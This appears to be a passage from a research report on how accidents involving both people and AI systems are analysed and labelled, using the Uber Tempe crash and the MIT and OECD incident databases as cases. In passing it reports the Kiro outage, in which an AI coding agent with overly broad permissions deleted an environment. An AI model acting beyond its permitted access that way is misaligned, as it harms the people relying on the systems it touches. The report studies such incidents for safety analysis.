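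The U.S. Air Force likewise has a code for cases in which workspace design or automation "affected the actions of individuals" and led to a hazard or an unsafe act. This code is an awkward fit for Tempe. The misclassification affected what the car did, but the operator was looking down and didn't know about it. The system's success on so many earlier trips probably affected her actions. Read literally, the code applies more to the automation's good record than to the failure that helped to kill someone. A coder could reasonably reply that an earlier alert would have made her look up, but the entry would then be about a missing alert rather than the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian.

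Defenders of HFACS have a good answer to part of this criticism, since its upper levels exist to keep investigators from blaming only the operator. Shappell and Wiegmann call it "overly simplistic, if not naive" to write accidents off as pilot error, and they warn that even naming a "primary" cause is fraught with problems. The U.S. Department of Defense tells investigators to look beyond one person's actions and doesn't limit the number of codes they can use. In the Tempe analysis, the upper levels include Uber's failure to anticipate how its drivers would behave, which the label "driver error" would leave out.

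But moving up the levels only shifts the analysis from the operator to supervisors and managers, who are also people, so a coder who has to choose between "human" and "AI" will still choose "human". Dekker (2017) contrasts an old view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a newer one, in which it is the starting point for asking what was wrong with people's tools, tasks and surroundings. He counts "loss of situation awareness", "procedural violation" and "managerial deficiencies" as human error under other names. The first two are almost exactly the two unsafe acts in the operator's part of the Tempe analysis. By his standard, an investigation can reach the top level of HFACS and still conclude with human error.

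This may not be a flaw in HFACS, which was not designed to compare people with machines. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) describes it as a tool for analysing the human causes of accidents. Military investigators also have to separate "materiel" (equipment) failures from human ones, so the file can record a faulty sensor separately. The problem arises when a database keeps only the HFACS codes from the file and counts them. Of the 12 Tempe entries, only the misclassification describes something the machine did wrong. Uber's engineers chose to disable the braking, although that entry is in the technology category.

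Coders who use only the lower levels make the bias worse. If they stop at unsafe acts, the Tempe crash has two entries about the operator, one about the pedestrian, and none about the machine. If they add the preconditions, the record includes the software and the disabled braking but still omits all of Uber's supervision. A reader would learn that the operator was distracted and overloaded, but not that anyone had planned her work.

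Coders may stop early for understandable reasons. Shappell and Wiegmann observe that most investigations concentrate on unsafe acts and therefore find most of their causes there. The military guide also advises coders to be willing to drop contentious codes. That is reasonable when two codes are nearly the same, but in a joint failure the contentious codes may be the important ones. Coders often have even less information about AI incidents. A coder who had only Amazon's "user error" statement about the Kiro outage could fill in the lowest level but would have to guess at the others.

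The crash shows how a careful coder using HFACS could follow the instructions and still code a joint failure as human error, but one case can't show how often this happens.

### AcciMap

AcciMap is a method for tracing the causes of an accident across a whole society. It comes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued in 1997 that accidents arise from normal variations in many people's behaviour, not just from exceptional mistakes. The standard version has six levels, from top to bottom: government, regulators, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself.

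An analyst begins with an Actor Map, a chart of everyone who shared responsibility for safety, arranged by level. The analyst then lists what each of them did or failed to do, draws arrows from one decision or event to another to show how they interacted, and uses the finished diagram to suggest changes at every level.

For Tempe, Stanton and colleagues used eight levels, adding national committees and international influences. They identified 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. The lack of standards for designing and testing automated cars is at the top. Uber's choices, such as having operators work alone on eight-hour shifts, are further down. The operator's distraction is near the bottom, among the driving processes, and arrows link it to what came before. The same sequence of events includes the software's trouble recognising Herzberg and then the emergency braking's failure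 to respond.

By design, the diagram makes it hard for a reader to conclude that the operator was the sole cause. Stanton and Salmon, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, say that the method moves attention away from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences that were "necessary for the collision to occur".

Calling every such influence "necessary" is a strong claim, because it makes each one a but-for cause. Some of them probably were but-for causes. If Uber had kept two operators in the car, the second might well have seen Herzberg or told the driver to put the phone away. The evidence that the eight-hour shifts contributed is weaker, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no sign of fatigue. An arrow in an AcciMap shows that an analyst thought one thing influenced another, but not how good the evidence was.

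An AcciMap can also obscure the machine's role. The researchers drew up 21 possible recommendations, including new laws, a second driver, better street lighting and a rule that drivers put phones in the glovebox. None was directly about Uber making its software better at recognising pedestrians, although Uber's later simulation suggests that this would have prevented the crash. The closest were to analyse human and technical risks and to leave Volvo's safety systems switched on.

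The recommendation about lighting rested on an early mistake that a careful method did not correct. Stanton and colleagues believed that the road had no lighting, but NTSB investigators who visited at night in the days after the crash found the streetlights bright enough for the operator to have seen Herzberg crossing. The researchers also thought that Uber's software had tried to use an emergency brake that engineers had disabled. The final report instead describes two separate systems: Volvo's, which was off, and Uber's own, which was designed to restrict braking. Classifiers that work from early news reports risk similar mistakes.

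AcciMap has no fixed list of factors, so it suits any industry, but two analysts may describe the same factor in different words or choose different actors, which makes their diagrams hard to combine. Researchers have written category lists for some fields, including lorry crashes and outdoor activities, and AI incidents would need their own. *Complexity theory in accident causation* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) used AcciMap to look in 11 catastrophes for 15 conditions that researchers associate with accidents in complex systems. It concluded that the conditions seemed to play a part, but that the exercise called AcciMap's own capability into question.

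### STAMP and CAST

The engineer Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) attributes accidents to inadequate control somewhere in a system. A system is safe while its controllers, which can be drivers, software, managers or governments, enforce constraints such as "the car must not hit a person". Each controller acts on the level below and needs feedback from it, as a thermostat needs a reading of the room's temperature.

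CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory) is the method for applying this idea to an accident. The analyst lays out the levels of the system and identifies the accident, the hazards and the flaws in control. The next step is to draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part, and to ask which control actions were unsafe and how they came about. Remedies come last. The flaws fall into three groups:

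- A controller did not enforce a constraint, perhaps because nobody had identified the hazard.
- A controller gave the right command, but something went wrong in carrying it out.
- Feedback was missing, late or wrong.

According to Stanton and colleagues' analysis of the Tempe crash, governments had no rules for testing automated cars safely, Volvo had allowed Uber's engineers to disable its braking, and Uber's training did not guard against drivers using their phones. The car did not warn the driver about the pedestrian, and its emergency braking did not activate. Stanton and colleagues describe the misclassification of the pedestrian as an interaction between the car's operation and its surroundings.

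In CAST, the operator's inattention is mainly something Uber failed to control, rather than something she did, as it was in HFACS. The software is also easier to place than in HFACS. It was steering and braking the car, so it was a controller, as was the operator. Both had a faulty picture of the road, in her case because she wasn't looking. On this reading, both failed to enforce the same constraint, and neither has to be a precondition for the other.

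The researchers concluded that the failures in Tempe were mainly failures of control, not feedback. The NTSB's final report makes that less convincing. The system sent the operator no alert when it began to suppress braking, and Uber's managers rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown them what operators were doing. Both are failures of feedback, and each deprived a human controller of information that might have changed the outcome.

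CAST may have a bias of its own because, according to the comparison study, it can suit technical failures better than complex human and organisational ones, which are harder to place in a diagram of controls. It also assumes a hierarchy, which real organisations don't always have. For example, Arizona could order Uber to stop testing but had no process for reviewing the company's safety plans.

### What investigators look for

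The same two failures moved from one part of a framework to another, which fits an argument by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They studied eight manuals for accident investigators and found that each contained a model of how accidents happen, whether stated or implied. They argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model. The organisation then typically sets out to fix those causes. If a manual has a detailed list of human errors and one line for technology, its users will probably find a lot of human error and fix that.

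IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has published a similar warning that the models behind accident analysis are "rarely visible or explicitly recognised". The same article also says that causal reasoning is no longer sufficient for complex industrial plants. That seems too strong for Tempe, where the simulations and braking tests support fairly definite statements about what would have prevented the crash. An investigator would be wrong to give up those statements because the system was complicated.

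The study of manuals shows what investigators are told to look for, but it doesn't test what they find. The Tempe comparison comes closer to doing so, although the same team applied all eight methods and already knew the main facts. Perhaps for that reason, the HFACS, AcciMap and CAST analyses all included the phone, the misclassification and the disabled braking. They differed in where they placed these factors and in what each factor seemed to explain.

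Fault tree analysis, another of the eight methods, starts from the accident and works down through the events that had to combine to produce it. The Tempe tree has three main branches: the pedestrian crossed in the wrong place, the emergency braking did not activate, and the driver intervened too late. This method did lose something, since the team's description of the tree doesn't mention the misclassification. The tree is still a useful check on the larger diagrams because it applies the but-for test. It joins the branches with "and", so removing any one of them should have prevented the crash.

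### Labour and counting

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap, together with the Actor Map, for a proposed body to investigate road crashes in Britain. They rated AcciMap the best overall and the most practical of the eight methods. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), another version of the study, shows that the comparison used expert judgement. One set of criteria came from Rasmussen's own principles of how accidents happen, and the researchers admit that AcciMap's high score on these is perhaps unsurprising. They found little evidence on reliability for most of the methods, a problem that a later section discusses.

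Their recommendation also had a limit. Britain has about 1,700 road deaths a year, and they accepted that nobody could afford to analyse all of them with AcciMap. They proposed to keep it for the worst crashes and for types that keep recurring. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers a similar number of incidents, so the same problem applies, unless language models can do the work cheaply and well. (Researchers have tested them with HFACS, as a later section describes.)

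A fixed list like the one in HFACS therefore suits a database meant to produce totals, because records with the same code can be added together. The database doesn't have to keep the order of HFACS's levels. CAST gives a principled reason to record what the software did wrong at the same level as what the person did wrong. AcciMap is a reminder to keep fields for the company and the regulator, and to mark them "unknown" when the reports have no information about them. For a few serious, fully investigated incidents, an AcciMap or CAST analysis is probably worth the extra work, and it can also reveal factors missing from the fixed list.

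| | HFACS | AcciMap | STAMP with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Coded list of failures on four levels | Diagram of decisions and events, with arrows between levels | Diagram of who controls what, with the flaws in control and feedback |
| Labour | Moderate: choosing codes is simple, but the upper levels need a proper investigation | High for every case in a large database, though practical for selected ones | High: drawing the control structure takes time and expert knowledge |
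| Suitability for counting | Good, but the totals describe human failures much better than machine failures | Poor without an agreed list of actors and factors | Limited: the types of flaw can be counted, but each control structure is specific to its case |

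## How AI incident databases label causes with language models

The MIT AI Incident Tracker and the OECD's AIM are the two main automated systems for labelling AI incidents, and neither uses HFACS, AcciMap or CAST. In the MIT tracker, a language model picks the cause from three options. AIM has no field for the cause, although the explanations its models write contain many causal claims. Both systems rely mostly on news reports, but they select and process them differently.

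### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The tracker takes its material from the AIID, whose editors review the reports that people submit. By March 2026 it had processed 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Mylius describes two requests, or calls, to a language model for each incident:

1. The model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident and identifies the harms they describe. In the same call it assigns a risk domain, a narrower subdomain and the causal fields, including the cause label.
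2. In a separate call, the model rates how severe each type of harm was.

The second call receives only a structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings. But the model assigns the cause label in the first call, where it still sees every headline and company statement. A list of harms would not be enough to identify a cause, but a neutral timeline of who did what might be. One call could write the timeline and another could choose the label from it. Some of the slant in the reports would probably remain in the timeline, but the model would at least choose the label without seeing headlines that had already assigned blame.

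The tool stores a short justification for every decision, so a reader can check which facts the model cited. It also gives each incident a confidence rating, based on whether the reports had enough information to classify it reliably. A high rating could mislead when a person and an AI system fail together, because the reports may describe both failures in full and still give no reason to call one the main cause.

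In April 2025 the tool used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative said the tool was using Sonnet 4, although it had already tested the newer Sonnet 4.6. It had compared eight models, as a later section describes, and planned to relabel the whole database with a new model and revised instructions. By November the tracker's website credited the work to a pipeline from Arcola AI but didn't name the model. The same incident may get a different label after the next update, so anyone who cites a label from the site should record the date.

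The tracker's MIT AI Risk Initiative page for individual incidents now also lists possible causes that the model identified. The list could help with joint failures, because the model otherwise has to choose a single category within each taxonomy. In June the team suggested that a future version could instead score how relevant every category is. The suggestion was about risk domains, but the same method would let a model give both "human" and "AI" high scores for the same incident.

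### The OECD monitor

AIM begins with news events. In September 2025 the OECD described the process as follows:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as "self-driving car".
2. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
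3. The models classify each article in the same way, this time from its content. The event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from the top three articles, which must come from different outlets. The ranking depends on how prominent each outlet is in its country.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

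The vote in the third step can overturn the first classification. If the models classify an event as an incident but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, it becomes a hazard. The vote checks only whether harm occurred, not who caused it. It is a weaker check when several outlets have rewritten the same story, because each version counts as a separate vote.

Some joint failures may never reach the vote. If the first articles about a crash blame a distracted driver and don't mention that a driver-assistance system was on, Event Registry probably wouldn't tag the event as AI-related. AIM would then tend to miss joint failures that reporters treated as purely human. How often this happens is unclear, but these omissions would make the machine's part in joint failures look more prominent than it is.

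The OECD has changed the process since it published that description. Entries from November 2026 in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* refer to two further categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The models may also have changed, so the three named above are the last ones the OECD is known to have used.

#### What counts as an incident

Under the OECD's 2024 definition, an AI system's part in an incident can be direct or indirect, and ordinary use counts as well as malfunction. The event must also lead to at least one of these harms:

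- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

This definition determines whether an event belongs in the database, not who was at fault. An event can meet it whether a driver misused a working system or a system failed an attentive driver, and any joint failure that does one of these kinds of harm meets it regardless of which party contributed more. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare it with other definitions. The EU's AI Act also counts both direct and indirect harm when it defines the serious incidents that companies must report. A broad definition makes sense there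 because a report is a way to start finding out what happened. The AIID's wording is looser still, requiring only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm or near harm.

The roughly 19,000 entries in AIM in November 2026 are therefore events in which AI was thought to have played some part, or could have, but which it did not necessarily cause.

Even that broad test can fail in practice. One entry describes an outage of more than 12 hours that affected Microsoft's Outlook email, Teams meetings and AI assistant, Copilot. The model's explanation included Microsoft's denial that AI was the cause, but the model still classified the outage as an AI incident, partly because Copilot was "affected and part of the impacted services". If a server fault took down all three services, though, the outage affected Copilot just as it affected Outlook. Losing Copilot may well have disrupted some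 people's work, which would be a reason to include the event, but that would not make Copilot a cause of the email and meeting problems.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines AIM with the AIID and another collection, and applies a stricter screen to events found only in AIM. A language model keeps one of these events only if harm occurred and an AI system was "part of how the harm came about". Its instructions generally exclude "generic IT failures", so the screen would probably exclude the Microsoft outage.

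AIM has no cause field. The closest is "autonomy level", with values such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop". These describe how much the system could do without a person, not whether the person did their part. A driver who is supposed to supervise a car is in the loop even while looking at a phone. Claims about cause appear only in the explanations, where the model can write "malfunction" when "use" would have been enough, as it did for the Kiro outage. A researcher who counted mentions of "malfunction" in these texts would partly be measuring the model's choice of words.

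### Labels from the first days of news

AIM runs every day on events that are one to four days old. It collects articles for four days, and o3-mini writes the summary and other details when the entry is added. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to spot new harms quickly, but most findings about cause come much later.

The four-day period starts with the news event, which can come long after the harm. The Financial Times broke the Kiro story two months after the outage and Amazon replied a day later, so both sides of that dispute fell within the period. But the NTSB published its report on the Tempe crash the year after the crash, and the jury in the Benavides case reached its verdict more than six years after the crash in that case. The first articles about Tempe could not have included the NTSB's findings that Uber's software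 delayed braking for a second and that supervisors rarely watched the recordings of their operators.

Early errors can favour either the person or the AI. After a car crash, the police may soon know that the driver was holding a phone, while the evidence about the software is in logs that the manufacturer controls. When a coding agent is involved in an outage, a newspaper may cover it only because of the AI, and details of who set the agent's permissions may come later or never. In either case, an organisation's failures are perhaps the easiest to miss, since they often emerge only when someone obtains its records or interviews its staff.

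A later finding may not correct the entry either. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Articles about an investigator's report could therefore create a second entry for the same crash, and articles about a verdict could create a third. A reader might then find the driver blamed in one entry and the car blamed in another, and count two incidents.

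*Whose Risks Count?* treats investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident. That is the right rule, but the paper's software can't always apply it. Unless two records share an AIID number or an article link, the software compares them only if they are dated within 45 days of each other, so it could easily fail to connect an incident to a verdict six years later.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that a database that counts some incidents more than once is probably still a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many harms go unreported. That may be true of the total, but the argument doesn't extend to the share of incidents caused by people or machines, because the missing incidents may have a different mix of causes from the duplicated ones.

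The MIT tracker depends less on reports from the first days after an incident. AIID editors can add reports to an old incident, and the tracker's team can run the classifier again. But somebody has to submit the investigation's findings, and somebody has to update the label. This can be slow. The copy of the tracker's labels on the AIID's site showed the same totals on 12 August 2026 as on 26 July, with 988 labelled incidents. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AIID's incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July. So only about six in ten incidents had a label there.

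A database could make early labels safer to use by storing the date of the newest source with each one. Users could then exclude the labels that predate any investigation, or at least count them separately.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

The tracker's cause label comes from a taxonomy originally designed to sort risks described in the literature. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 risks from 65 documents about the dangers of AI. To classify them, they adapted an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy into three fields: Entity, Intent and Timing. People coded the risks, and a language model later used the same fields for incidents in the AIID.

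| Field | Value | Meaning | Risks in the literature | AIID incidents, 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans caused it | 39% | 281 (28%) |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system caused it | 41% | 699 (71%) |
| | Other | Another cause, or ambiguous | 20% | 8 (1%) |
| Intent | Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% | 416 (42%) |
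| | Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% | 560 (57%) |
| | Other | Intent not clearly specified | 31% | 12 (1%) |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | Before the AI is deployed | 13% | 22 (2%) |
| | Post-deployment | After the AI is trained and deployed | 62% | 958 (97%) |
| | Other | Time not clearly specified | 25% | 8 (1%) |

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, "without interpretation", so the Entity label records whatever the source "presented as the main cause". This rule was sensible for a survey of what other researchers had written. For an incident, however, the label describes the coverage. The "AI" label on the Kiro outage is defensible by that standard, given the headlines in its AIID record, but it is a mistake to read "71% AI" as a finding about what caused the incidents. The definition also gives no guidance for sources that disagree,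 as Amazon and the Financial Times did.

The examples in the definition of "human" causes make coders more likely to give joint failures that label. According to the AI Incident Database, human causes include "improper use of AI systems", which would cover a driver who looks at a phone while the car steers itself. They also include "choosing poor training data". If a car fails to recognise a stopped truck because its developers trained it on too few pictures of trucks, a coder could label the machine's part in the crash "human" as well. But "AI" covers harm from the system's own decisions or actions, and continuing towards the truck seems to qualify. Both definitions fit, and neither includes a rule for how far back to trace causes, so they don't settle which label to use.

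Intent has a different gap, because its definition doesn't specify whose goal matters. The totals imply that, of the 416 incidents labelled "intentional", at most 281 are also labelled "human" and at most 8 "other", so at least 127 must be labelled "AI". Some of these may be scams or fake videos, where a person intended the harm but the model labelled the AI that produced the material as the cause. Whatever the explanation, a reader can't assume that "AI" means a machine failed by accident.

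The timing label fits systems under test poorly. Slattery and colleagues counted a product as deployed when end users, and not just developers, were using it. On a literal reading, the fatal crash of Uber's test car in Tempe would be "pre-deployment", as would a coding error found before a product's release.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether taxonomies of future risks can be adapted to past incidents. The repository's taxonomy suggests that this will take more than reusing the definitions, because an author who warns about a risk can choose which cause to discuss, while a real crash involves all of its causes together.

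### Where a joint failure ends up

In the earlier example, a car is heading for a stopped truck and neither the driver nor the system brakes. A coder could choose "human" because the driver used the system improperly, "AI" because the system failed to brake, or "other" because the main cause is ambiguous.

The coder must also choose a subdomain. Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers harm from trusting AI too much, including "inappropriate use of AI in critical situations". Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that don't perform reliably under varying conditions. The driver's behavior fits 5.1 and the car's fits 7.3. Since the cause and the subdomain are separate fields, a coder could defend any of six combinations for the same crash. An incident with an AI coding agent has even more possible labels, because subdomain 5.2 includes people who delegate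 key decisions to AI and 7.1 includes systems that act against their users' goals.

"Other" is the only one of the three causes meant for ambiguous cases, yet the classifier used it for 8 of 988 incidents, or 0.8%. The people who coded risks from the literature used it for 20%. Part of that gap is expected, because risks in the literature can be abstract and involve nobody in particular, such as a warning about the complexity of the software used to build language models. A news story about an incident nearly always mentions a person or an AI system that could be labeled as the cause.

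Still, eight seems far too few to include most of the joint failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched two incident collections, the AIID and AIAAIC, for failures in the interaction between people and AI agents, and found 695 incidents that met its criteria. A check of 280 incidents that the search had passed over turned up 23 more. If that sample was typical, roughly 920 of some 3,700 incidents, or a quarter, would qualify. Not all of those would be joint failures in the sense used here, since one side may have done nothing wrong. But even if only one in ten were, they would make up about 2.5% of incidents, three times the share labelled "other".

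The subdomains offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. The AIID page lists only the five most common risk domains, which account for 948 of the 988 incidents. The other two domains, one of which contains overreliance, have at most 40 incidents between them. The subdomain for lack of capability or robustness has 253 alone. News reports may describe few cases of overreliance, or the classifier may tend to label joint failures as limits of the machine. Someone could test this by rereading a sample of the 253 and counting how often a person was supposed to be checking the system.

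Other researchers have reached quite different totals with different categories. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) coded 499 incidents separately for the harm, the type of failure and who was harmed, and traced most of them to "use-related issues". The MIT definition counts improper use as a human cause, so one might expect mostly human causes there too. The comparison is loose, because the 499 incidents involve only generative AI, while the AIID also covers systems such as self-driving cars and face recognition. Still, it suggests that the 71% depends heavily on who wrote the categories and who applied them.

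Limiting each incident to one cause is a design choice that the technology doesn't require. In *RiskNet* (2026), a large collection of incidents from the news, a language model drafts the labels and experts review them. An incident can have several risk domains but only one causal tag.

### Taxonomies that record more

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) was designed for the AIID by people who expected to know too little. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, begin from the fact that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact causes. Their coder works from what is usually known to what usually isn't:

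1. Identify the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, from the reports.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use them and expert knowledge to infer which technology the system used.
3. Use all of this to infer the technical failures that probably contributed.

The coder marks each label "known" or "potential". On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a known technical failure is one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident, and a potential one "probably" did. The coder can attach the passages that support a label and explain the reasoning in a comment. In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were "potential", and there were 3.8 technical failures per incident on average. The MIT taxonomy would have given each incident one cause, with no mark of doubt on the label itself.

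When a person and an AI system fail together, GMF records only the AI system's part. It can show that a car's software probably failed to generalise, meaning that it performed badly in conditions unlike its training data, but it has no field for the driver. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later. In the second step, a guess about one incident can also become evidence for a guess about the next, and the "potential" mark reduces this risk only if later coders pay attention to it.

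For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC. They coded causes separately from responsible entities, which included people and organisations, and allowed more than one of each per incident.

| Group of causes | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Organisations, such as failing to get users' consent | 58% |
| People interacting with AI, such as misusing or over-trusting it | 34% |
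| The AI's technical failures | 12% |
| Developers' decisions | 5% |
| Governments | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some incidents have causes in several groups. In one of these, a clear joint failure, a facial recognition system wrongly identified a woman as a banned shoplifter, and she had to leave the store even after showing three forms of photo identification. The researchers use this case as an example of machine error, possible AI bias and people over-trusting the AI. A coder with the MIT taxonomy would have had to choose between the system that made the match and the staff who ignored her identification.

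Separating cause from responsibility helps in another of their cases. Employees of a home-security company used their unrestricted access to watch customers' private videos. The employees caused the harm, but the researchers also hold the company partly responsible for failing to control access. The same distinction would let a coder record an engineer's action in the Kiro outage without implying that the engineer was responsible for the access rules.

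The researchers don't always keep to the distinction, since their list of responsible entities includes the AI's algorithms, which have no duties to neglect. The 12% for technical failures also can't be compared with the tracker's 71% for "AI", because the sample consists largely of incidents involving fake images and misused personal data, and leaves out most crashes and outages. The two figures still show how much a category for organisations can cover. In the MIT taxonomy, a company that collected data without consent would have to be labelled "human", "AI" or "other".

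GMF marks how certain each cause is but covers only technical causes, while the AIAAIC taxonomy covers people and organisations but doesn't mark certainty. A record of the Kiro outage would need both the certainty marks and the wider coverage. It would mark Kiro's use and the overly broad permissions as known, and Kiro's deletion of the environment as potential.

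## Writing labelling rules for failures shared by a person and a machine

Labelling rules are the written instructions for applying a taxonomy. This invented joint failure will serve as a test case for them.

A hospital uses software that reads a patient's record and recommends a dose. A nurse has accepted two hundred of its recommendations, all correct. The next recommendation is an adult dose for a seven-year-old, three times too high. The nurse accepts it without checking the dosing chart, and the child becomes seriously ill. The hospital issues a statement blaming the nurse. Months later, a government inspector confirms what happened. The inspector also finds that the software was only for adults, that the hospital had installed it on a children's ward anyway, and that the lack of an on-screen warning made the mistake easier to miss.

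Whoever writes the rules has several choices to make before anyone labels this case.

### One cause, several causes or a score

Causes are easiest to count when each incident has a single main cause, because the shares add up to 100%. But the rules then need a tie-break for joint failures, and these tie-breaks often depend on how the incident was written up. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents at a cloud service that runs language models. If an incident had several factors, they chose the one that appeared first in its summary. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, chose the category most prominent in the record and the engineers' discussions. In the nurse case, the hospital's statement mentions the nurse first, but a newspaper might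 well mention the software first.

Coders can instead record every factor that the evidence supports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses this approach with a taxonomy of 12 types of failure. But readers then can't treat the totals as shares of a whole.

A relevance score for every category would keep more detail. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used one to identify the work tasks involved in 286 incidents. A language model rated each of 171 tasks from 0 (not mentioned) to 3 (exposed to AI and involved in the incident). The researchers then kept only the 3s, which turned the scale back into a yes or no. That was probably wise, because a 2 for "human" and a 3 for "AI" would look precise but mean little unless the rules defined every step of the scale.

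Recording several factors seems best for joint failures, because a single label leaves out the other factors. Anyone who needs a single label can still derive it from the list.

When a field can hold only one value, coders can still flag doubtful cases. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gave each of 487 records one causal role, such as "agent acted" or "human acted on output", and flagged 113 as debatable. They found that 33% of the "agent acted" records involved actual harm, and used the flags to calculate that this figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records were classified.

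### How far back to trace each failure

The stopping rule can reverse a label, so coders need it in writing, and it should treat people and machines alike. Tracing causes "as far back as the reports go" does not treat them alike, because reports of a crash may cover the driver's whole evening but none of the developers' decisions.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests a workable place to stop tracing the causes of a machine's failure. It separates the agent's own error, which is closest to the incident, from the design choices and surroundings that led to it, such as the tools available to the agent. A coder can treat a person the same way by recording what the person did and the training, workload and equipment behind it, then stopping there. In the nurse case, this rule includes the hospital's decision to install the software but not the budget that may have prompted it. It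 also leaves out regulators, which would be a serious gap in a database meant to inform policy.

Inattention should have its own field, separate from whatever made it more likely. "The nurse didn't check" and "the screen gave no warning" can both be true, and they call for different remedies. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the coders relied on observable evidence and did not infer states of mind. The paper cites a Tesla driver who had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of his fatal trip, which is much easier to verify than a claim that he had become complacent. Its taxonomy puts this case under dependence on a machine and the Kiro outage under a separate category, permissions that outgrow their original purpose.

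Poor monitoring, misleading marketing and excessive permissions belong in the field for what made the inattention likely, but only if a source connects them to what the person did. An advertisement that exaggerates a car's abilities didn't contribute to a crash if it didn't affect what the driver believed. For permissions, coders can borrow a rule from Kumar and colleagues, who judge an agent's autonomy by the authority it exercised in the event and ignore the product's marketing.

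This field will often be empty. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* used two incident collections and reports that neither records whether there was an approval step, or how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm.

### Whether the machine met its specification

The rules should distinguish three kinds of failure. The machine may have broken its specification. It may have done what its designers intended while somebody used it beyond its limits, as in the nurse case. Or it may have met its specification in normal use, but the specification was poor. Rules without the third category have no good place for the braking delay that Uber designed into its Tempe test car.

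Coders using the codebook for *Whose Risks Count?* make a related distinction between harm from using a system for the purpose its provider gives and harm from misuse. Harm from a system's errors or design counts as "within purpose" if people were using the system for what it is evidently for. A broken machine and a badly designed one therefore get the same value, so a cause record needs another field to tell them apart. The nurse case would probably count as misuse by the hospital.

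Manufacturers write a system's limits and have an incentive to write them narrowly. A car may also allow uses that its manual rules out, as Tesla's did in the Benavides case. The label "used beyond its limits" should therefore not clear the manufacturer. The codebook sensibly treats whether misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a legal question, but a coder can still record whether the machine allowed the misuse.

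### Sources and missing evidence

Under the same codebook, every label needs a source and the shortest passage from it that supports the label, copied exactly. If the passage isn't in the source, the label is void. A program can check whether the passage is there, which helps when the coder is a language model that might invent a quotation.

A genuine quotation proves only that somebody made the claim, as Kumar and colleagues point out about their own records. The rules should therefore also require a tag for the kind of source: an investigator's or court's finding, an interested party's statement, or a press report. Amazon's claim of "user error" would then be tagged as an interested party's statement. Under the codebook for *Whose Risks Count?*, a harm counts as reported if a lawsuit alleges it. That may work for harms, but the same rule for causes would record every accusation as a cause.

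Coders also need an "insufficient evidence" answer. In 390 of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, the sources didn't establish how the safeguards had performed. When a report didn't mention a safeguard, the coders recorded "unknown", because the safeguard could still have existed.

Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, describe a World Health Organization (WHO) system for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. It has one category for cases that are waiting for more information and another for cases that nobody can assess. An AI incident database could use both categories, since a case labelled from the first news reports may only need an investigation before it can be assessed.

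The rules must also limit when coders can give this answer. In a joint failure, a coder may hesitate between the two causes even when the evidence for both is excellent, which is a reason to record both.

### A sample rule set

1. Record every act, omission or machine behaviour without which the harm would probably not have happened. Include any that would have been enough to cause the harm by itself.
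2. For people and machines alike, go back one step from each failure, to the design choices and working conditions behind it, and stop there.
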